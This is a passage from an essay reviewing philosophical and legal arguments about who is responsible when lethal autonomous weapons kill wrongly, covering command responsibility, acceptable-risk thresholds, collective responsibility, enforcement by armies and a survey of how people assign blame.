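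Calling the weapon a tool does less to establish responsibility in criminal law than in ethics. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which calls for a ban on these weapons, finds that even if the weapon is a tool, the operator would be directly responsible for a war crime only if she deployed it intending to commit one. The commander who accepts a 2% risk in the valley does not intend a wrongful strike, so she may owe the relatives an explanation and still be innocent of a war crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly defines the accountability gap as the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility to people who have little or no control over the weapon.

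### Command responsibility

If the weapon is more like a soldier, the law has another way to hold the commander liable, through command responsibility, a doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes they did not order. Schieman traces it to Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for failing to stop his troops committing atrocities in the Philippines. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions holds superiors liable if they knew, or should have concluded from information they had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch adds that the superior must have had effective control over the subordinate.

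Schieman supports his view that commanders are directly responsible for the killing by citing General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and whom we blame far more than the men who dropped the bombs. But LeMay intended to burn the cities. His case shows that commanders can be more to blame than the people who carry out their orders, but not whether they are to blame when a weapon does something they did not order.

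Human Rights Watch also doubts that command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A crime needs a guilty state of mind, which a machine cannot have. According to Oimann, Chengeta (2016) objects similarly in *Accountability gap* that command responsibility rests on the wrongdoing of subordinates, and these weapons cannot act consciously. This is a strong objection to applying the existing law, but not much of a moral objection. If an officer knows that her aircraft is likely to kill prisoners and launches it anyway, her guilt hardly depends on whether the aircraft has a guilty mind. States could change the law to reflect this.

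The objections about knowledge and prevention are harder to answer. A commander would know about an unlawful attack in advance only if the weapon reported its target first, and if she could then veto the strike, the weapon would not be fully autonomous. More often, the question would be whether she had "reason to know", which requires information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Human Rights Watch asks whether one aircraft's mistaken bombing of civilians would count as a warning about every aircraft with the same software, and whether it would also be a warning that they may misjudge how much civilian harm a target justifies. Even a commander who had been warned might be unable to stop an attack, because the weapon acts too fast, the communications link is down, or only specialists can reprogram it. And, as Sparrow argued, nobody can punish the weapon afterwards.

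These questions have reasonable answers in many cases. When one weapon malfunctions, a commander has good reason to suspect the same fault in others running identical software, probably better reason than one soldier's crimes give for suspecting another soldier. A commander who cannot call off an attack can still prevent it by not launching the weapon. Human Rights Watch's argument is most persuasive for the first atrocity of its kind, before anyone has received a report that would raise alarm.

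Oimann objects that commanders ordinarily train their subordinates, whereas other people will largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. She worries that we might blame commanders merely for their position in the hierarchy. This objection is particularly awkward for Schieman, who says that command responsibility consists largely of routine work, such as training soldiers, counselling them and recording how they perform, through which a commander learns whom she can trust to kill lawfully. An officer who receives a finished weapon from a contractor has done none of this. Schulzke can accept the objection more easily, because he already holds the weapon's creators responsible, along with the superiors who approved it. That leaves the officer responsible for when and where she uses the weapon, and for how much she has found out about it.

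### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that this is enough for meaningful control, even if nobody can intervene once the weapon is on its way. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop, where they can limit the weapon's range and payload, the area and hours in which it operates, and the evidence it needs before it fires. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets using radar, sound and ground vibrations and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

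Wood calls a weapon used in this way a "will-extending" system because it carries out a decision its user has already made. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to stop deciding for themselves. His main example is software that recommends targets to a human who has the final say. Because it is easy to defer to the software, that person can have less real control than someone who launches an autonomous weapon after thinking carefully about its limits.

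If the anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer despite these precautions, Wood says the officer still had control, just as a soldier controls a grenade although he cannot predict where every fragment will go. Like Himmelreich, he thinks nobody fully controls outcomes. But he assumes the weapon does not keep learning after its release, and he says weapons that learn in the field probably should not be deployed at all. The machines that worried Matthias and Sparrow learn from experience. Wood therefore has a good answer for weapons that follow fixed rules, but he comes close to Sparrow's practical conclusion about weapons that learn.

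The law of war requires commanders to be able to foresee the effects of their weapons, so Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that they may not use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances. On this view, a commander who deploys one anyway can be blamed, and if she says that nobody could have known what it would do, she is admitting that she should not have launched it. Filler therefore thinks that a simple, predictable weapon can be ethically preferable to a more advanced one. He also warns that a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill the wrong people. This could happen if its makers trained it in cities, where certain behaviour suggests hostility, and the army used it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is normal.

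This is probably the best reply to Human Rights Watch's point about knowledge, because it treats the commander's ignorance as a fault. It works less well if she had good reason to believe she understood the weapon. If the testers told her the risk was 2% and it was really 20%, we should ask what the testers did wrong. Filler's account allows for this, since he divides responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states according to the decisions each makes.

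Audit trails can help establish who made those decisions. Filler points out that a machine can record what information it had and which options it rejected more fully than a frightened soldier can. But he insists that such a record is evidence for holding people to account and does not itself make anyone accountable. Even with a full log of the attack on the surrendering soldiers, investigators would have to decide whom to blame.

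Filler also compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command, which supports the idea that commanders answer for what they delegate. But losing a command is much less serious than being convicted of a war crime, and the Navy doesn't need proof that the captain could have prevented the collision to relieve her.

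Official policy also places responsibility on the people who authorise and use these weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which Wood quotes, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that trained operators be able to readily understand the weapon. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* finds widespread but not unanimous agreement in the UN talks that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. The UN expert group's 2025 draft adds that autonomous weapons must operate under a responsible chain of command, and that the people responsible for their use must be able to adequately predict and explain the weapons' effects.

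## Harm that is no individual's fault

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a group of surrendering soldiers even though its designers tested it thoroughly, the officials who approved it checked the designers' work, and the commander understood its limits and kept within them. Smith, in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, traces hard cases like this to the unpredictable way a weapon interacts with its surroundings. Most of the replies to Sparrow so far rely on finding somebody's mistake, and in this case nobody made one.

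### Accidents and acceptable risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some of these deaths would be nobody's fault, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use. They start with the example of a bridge, which no engineer can make safe against everything. Someone therefore has to decide how reliable it must be, weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against its value, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer that harm. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. For example, a bridge might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from –20 to +50°C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons.

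If a bridge collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. If the engineer met the legal standard and had no way of knowing that it was too lax, the public is responsible. But if the bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, and the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

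On this view, the same is true of weapons. Governments must set a tolerance level for how reliably a weapon avoids non-combatants, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. If they all do their part, and the tolerance level allows for one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants, nobody is to blame for that attack on a non-combatant. The tolerance level is the reliability that morality requires, and it makes no sense to blame people for not doing more than that.

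Someone may owe the victims compensation even when no individual is at fault. Simpson and Müller discuss mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations aren't enough to tell whether the drug meets the standard, because that depends on how many other patients have them. The company may owe that patient compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, investigators could not tell from one massacre whether a weapon was reliable enough. They would need its record over many missions, and the army might owe the victims' relatives compensation even if that record was good.

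It is less obvious that an army may impose this risk at all. Enemy civilians have not agreed to it, and the army seems to be protecting its own soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and explain it with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it seems wrong because it puts some people in more danger to make others safer.

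Simpson and Müller reply that autonomous weapons need not put anyone in more danger. Enemy civilians already face a risk from human soldiers. If the weapons reduce that risk, both the civilians and the soldiers who stay at home are better off, although the soldiers gain more. This is like a policy that removes a risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half, which is unequal but makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons endanger non-combatants less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as the technology allows.

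The argument is weakest in its comparison with human soldiers. Simpson and Müller liken the weapon to a dam that might burst but protects a valley from worse natural floods. But the people who build a dam did not cause the floods, whereas the army that sends the weapons is also the one that would have sent the soldiers. If it would not have attacked at all with its own soldiers' lives at stake, it can hardly claim that using the weapons spared enemy civilians. Simpson and Müller concede that making war too easy is a serious worry and do not try to answer it. Their argument is convincing mainly for wars that would happen anyway. Even then, the army would have to check the risk to surrendering soldiers separately, because a weapon could be safer than human troops for civilians but more dangerous for people trying to surrender.

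This account covers malfunctions in weapons whose goals the programmers have fixed. Sparrow's aircraft is more independent, and Simpson and Müller treat it differently. They agree with the Cambridge chapter that whoever arms child soldiers is responsible for what the children do, and they say the same of very independent weapons. They compare this to leaving a learner driver alone with the car keys. Giving a dangerous task to someone not quite competent to do it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for what follows.

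The two answers are hard to reconcile. Suppose a highly autonomous aircraft killed fewer innocent people than human pilots do, and nobody could make it any safer. Under Simpson and Müller's conditions, it would be hard to call the people who launched it negligent, so Simpson and Müller would apparently have to say that nobody was to blame for its massacres. Sparrow would say that this is the gap he described. Simpson and Müller add a reason for tolerating it, which is that a ban would leave more innocent people dead.

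### Responsibility as a group

Perhaps the people who use the weapon are responsible together, even if none of them is individually at fault. Miller (2025) bases this idea on a definition of joint action. People act jointly when each intentionally does their part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they share. Each must have that end only because the others do.

Miller's example is a drone strike with a human crew. A soldier sees a man digging and suspects he is burying a bomb. Analysts study the drone's video and conclude, correctly, that he is. The commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each of them is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. On his account, collective responsibility therefore belongs to the individuals, and the group is not a separate agent that could take the blame in their place.

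According to Miller, an army could hold only the commander officially responsible for the strike, or it could design the roles so that the analysts and the operator officially share responsibility for the result. People who take up a role acquire its duties, including moral duties they did not have before, and the army can discipline them if they fail in them. Miller thinks armies can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles like this. He also thinks there could be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, with heavier punishments for commanders than for their subordinates.

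How well this works depends on what people can still do once the weapon is active. Miller divides weapons into three kinds:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire unless a person decides that it should.
- With a human on the loop, it can fire without that decision, but a person can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody can override it after activation.

Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. He prefers weapons that need a human decision to fire, but accepts supervised ones where nothing else would work. For example, a ship's crew under attack from a squadron of aircraft cannot assess each target, but they can decide whether to let the system start firing and when to stop it.

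Miller's hardest case is a suicide pilot carrying a massive bomb towards a city. Someone could physically override the weapon used against the pilot, but nobody has time to make an informed decision about whether to. Miller thinks using the weapon might still be justified, and that the commanders who chose to deploy it would be jointly responsible for the result. But an override that nobody has time to use properly gives very little control, so this weapon is close to the kind he would ban. If commanders can be responsible for it because they deployed it, it is unclear why they could not also be responsible for a weapon with no override.

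Miller's definition also fits the drone crew much better than it fits the hard case. The crew shared the aim of killing a man if he was burying a bomb. Nobody in the hard case shared the aim of killing surrendering soldiers, so their joint action was deploying the weapon. Miller argues that if the authorities deployed the weapon when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable, they are responsible for the bad results, and designers and operators who knew share that responsibility. In an earlier policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) states that there is no moral responsibility gap even if there is a legal one, but in his later article he says only that "arguably" there is no moral gap.

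This gives the relatives of the dead several named people who are responsible for the outcome, which is much of what Sparrow demands. The relatives still have no one to blame, because Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. If everyone took due care and had good reason to deploy the weapon, they may owe the relatives an account of what they did without having done anything wrong.

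Conradie's *Autonomous Military Systems* (2023) also appeals to collective responsibility, but focuses on how the resulting burdens are distributed. This matters because a group cannot go to prison or feel remorse, so its members have to bear the consequences of its responsibility. Some burdens can pass to members who did nothing wrong. For instance, taxpayers can fund compensation, and a regiment can lose an honour through acts in which most of its soldiers had no part. Guilt does not pass from a group to its members so easily. A conscript who joined the week after a massacre might fairly help to pay compensation for it, but it would be absurd to convict him of it. Shared burdens therefore have the same limit as the responsibility that Smith wants institutions to assign.

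### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody's actions make them responsible for the deaths, someone could still agree beforehand to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. As a condition of office, a president or general would accept the blame, and any praise, for whatever the autonomous weapons do. In return, she would get the prestige of the job. Anyone who finds the risk too great should refuse, and if nobody will accept the responsibility, the army should not use the weapons.

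Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's reasons for not simply assigning responsibility to a commander, but argue that she can take it on by giving informed consent. People can create a relation just by agreeing to it, as when they let the word "chair" stand for chairs. In their view, a commander can connect herself in the same way to acts she did not cause. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but think that her consent makes it no longer arbitrary.

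Consent makes it fairer to impose a burden on someone, but it is much less clear that it makes her blameworthy. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend runs off with the money, and has no right to complain, but she has not stolen anything. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that moral responsibility requires some causal link to the act, and reply that we could give up that requirement for automated warfare. We could, but then "responsible" would mean only that someone has agreed to take the punishment, and the relatives might reasonably feel that the person punished had only volunteered and was not at fault.

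The blank check is more persuasive as a way of making leaders careful. A general who knows she will be punished for any massacre has a strong reason to ask about testing before she signs. If she signs without asking, she is to blame because of her recklessness rather than the agreement. In the hard case, she asked all the right questions, and the agreement is the only basis for blaming her.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022, which Chomanski (2023) examines in detail in *A Moral Bind?*. They ask designers, developers and users to take a "moral gambit", which means going ahead fully aware that the weapon may do something unpredicted, and accepting moral responsibility if it does. This spreads responsibility among people who played a key part in using the weapon, so it is closer to Schulzke's position than a blank check signed by one leader is. They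 also want safeguards, including an assessment of how predictable the weapon is, audits, and a procedure for identifying and correcting mistakes.

But Taddeo and Blanchard limit the gambit to non-lethal uses. Non-lethal weapons can still injure people and damage property, so the gambit is not trivial, but it doesn't cover the case of the surrendering soldiers. Anyone who wanted to extend it to lethal weapons would have to explain why Taddeo and Blanchard were wrong to exclude them.

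### Whether armies would enforce it

Chomanski, a philosopher, doubts that armies would hold anyone to such a bargain. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi. The Pentagon at first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by Islamic State, but admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law and left any discipline to commanders. In December two senior officers recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved their recommendation.

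Chomanski thinks this reflects the incentives inside armies. He quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and that a defendant's commanding officer could veto a prosecution. Troops have little reason to report one another, and commanders have little reason to pursue a case that might cast doubt on their judgement. Outsiders are unlikely to make up for this. Chomanski cites a count of just ten reporters covering the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

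The Kabul strike is awkward evidence because people disagree about whether anyone deserved punishment. If the investigators were right that nobody broke the law, it may have been a human version of the hard case, with no culprit for the army to protect. But it shows how few consequences follow when an army decides that a terrible mistake was nobody's fault, even when people chose the target and the strike drew worldwide attention. Chomanski reasonably expects less scrutiny for the non-lethal damage that Taddeo and Blanchard have in mind.

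Chomanski sees the opposite danger if enforcement worked. Officers would expect blame for any disaster a weapon caused but no blame for the deaths it might have prevented, so they would use it too rarely. Critics make the same complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration. Chomanski quotes a former official whose team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The official's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski also points to UN peacekeepers, who hardly ever use force to protect civilians, although most missions have allowed it since the Srebrenica massacre. He grants that fear of blame is only one of several likely reasons.

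This second danger matters only if the weapons would save lives, which is the same condition Simpson and Müller set. If a weapon is more dangerous than human soldiers, we should want officers to be afraid to use it.

Neither problem refutes Schulzke's claim about who is responsible. A general can be to blame for a massacre even if no court ever tries him. Armies also fail to punish people for killings that involve no autonomous weapons, so Chomanski's argument gives no special reason to reject autonomous weapons. But it does weaken Schulzke's suggestion that the existing hierarchy solves the problem. Sparrow argued partly that wars would become more brutal if there was nobody to prosecute. A chain of command whose members are responsible but never face consequences would not prevent that. Schulzke's reply is much stronger if investigators and prosecutors do not answer to the commanders they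 investigate.

### Whom people blame

Enforcement also depends on whether the public would blame the people Schulzke names. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers, leaving 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for the rest it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

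Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 respectively. Average responsibility across pilot and general did not differ significantly between the versions, so participants seem to have shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general.

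In Kneer and Christen's study, people blamed a general more for sending an autonomous system than for sending a person, but less than they blamed a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. Kneer and Christen's remark at one point that people partly excuse superiors who work with an autonomous system is therefore misleading. Some of the blame that the general escaped, compared with the pilot, went to the machine. Its average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan, although almost no philosopher thinks a machine can deserve blame. An army that wanted to protect its generals could exploit people's willingness to blame machines.

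An earlier experiment that Kneer and Christen cite, *Hiding Behind Machines*, is less encouraging for Schulzke. It measured blame by how much participants punished people, and found that superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a human. People may be more willing to call a superior responsible than to punish him.

Kneer and Christen also did not vary how careful the general had been, so their results do not show whether people would blame him even if he had done everything right. If they would, that might be a reason to protect him. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that our urge to see someone suffer for a harm cannot justify punishment when a robot caused it and no one is clearly to blame.
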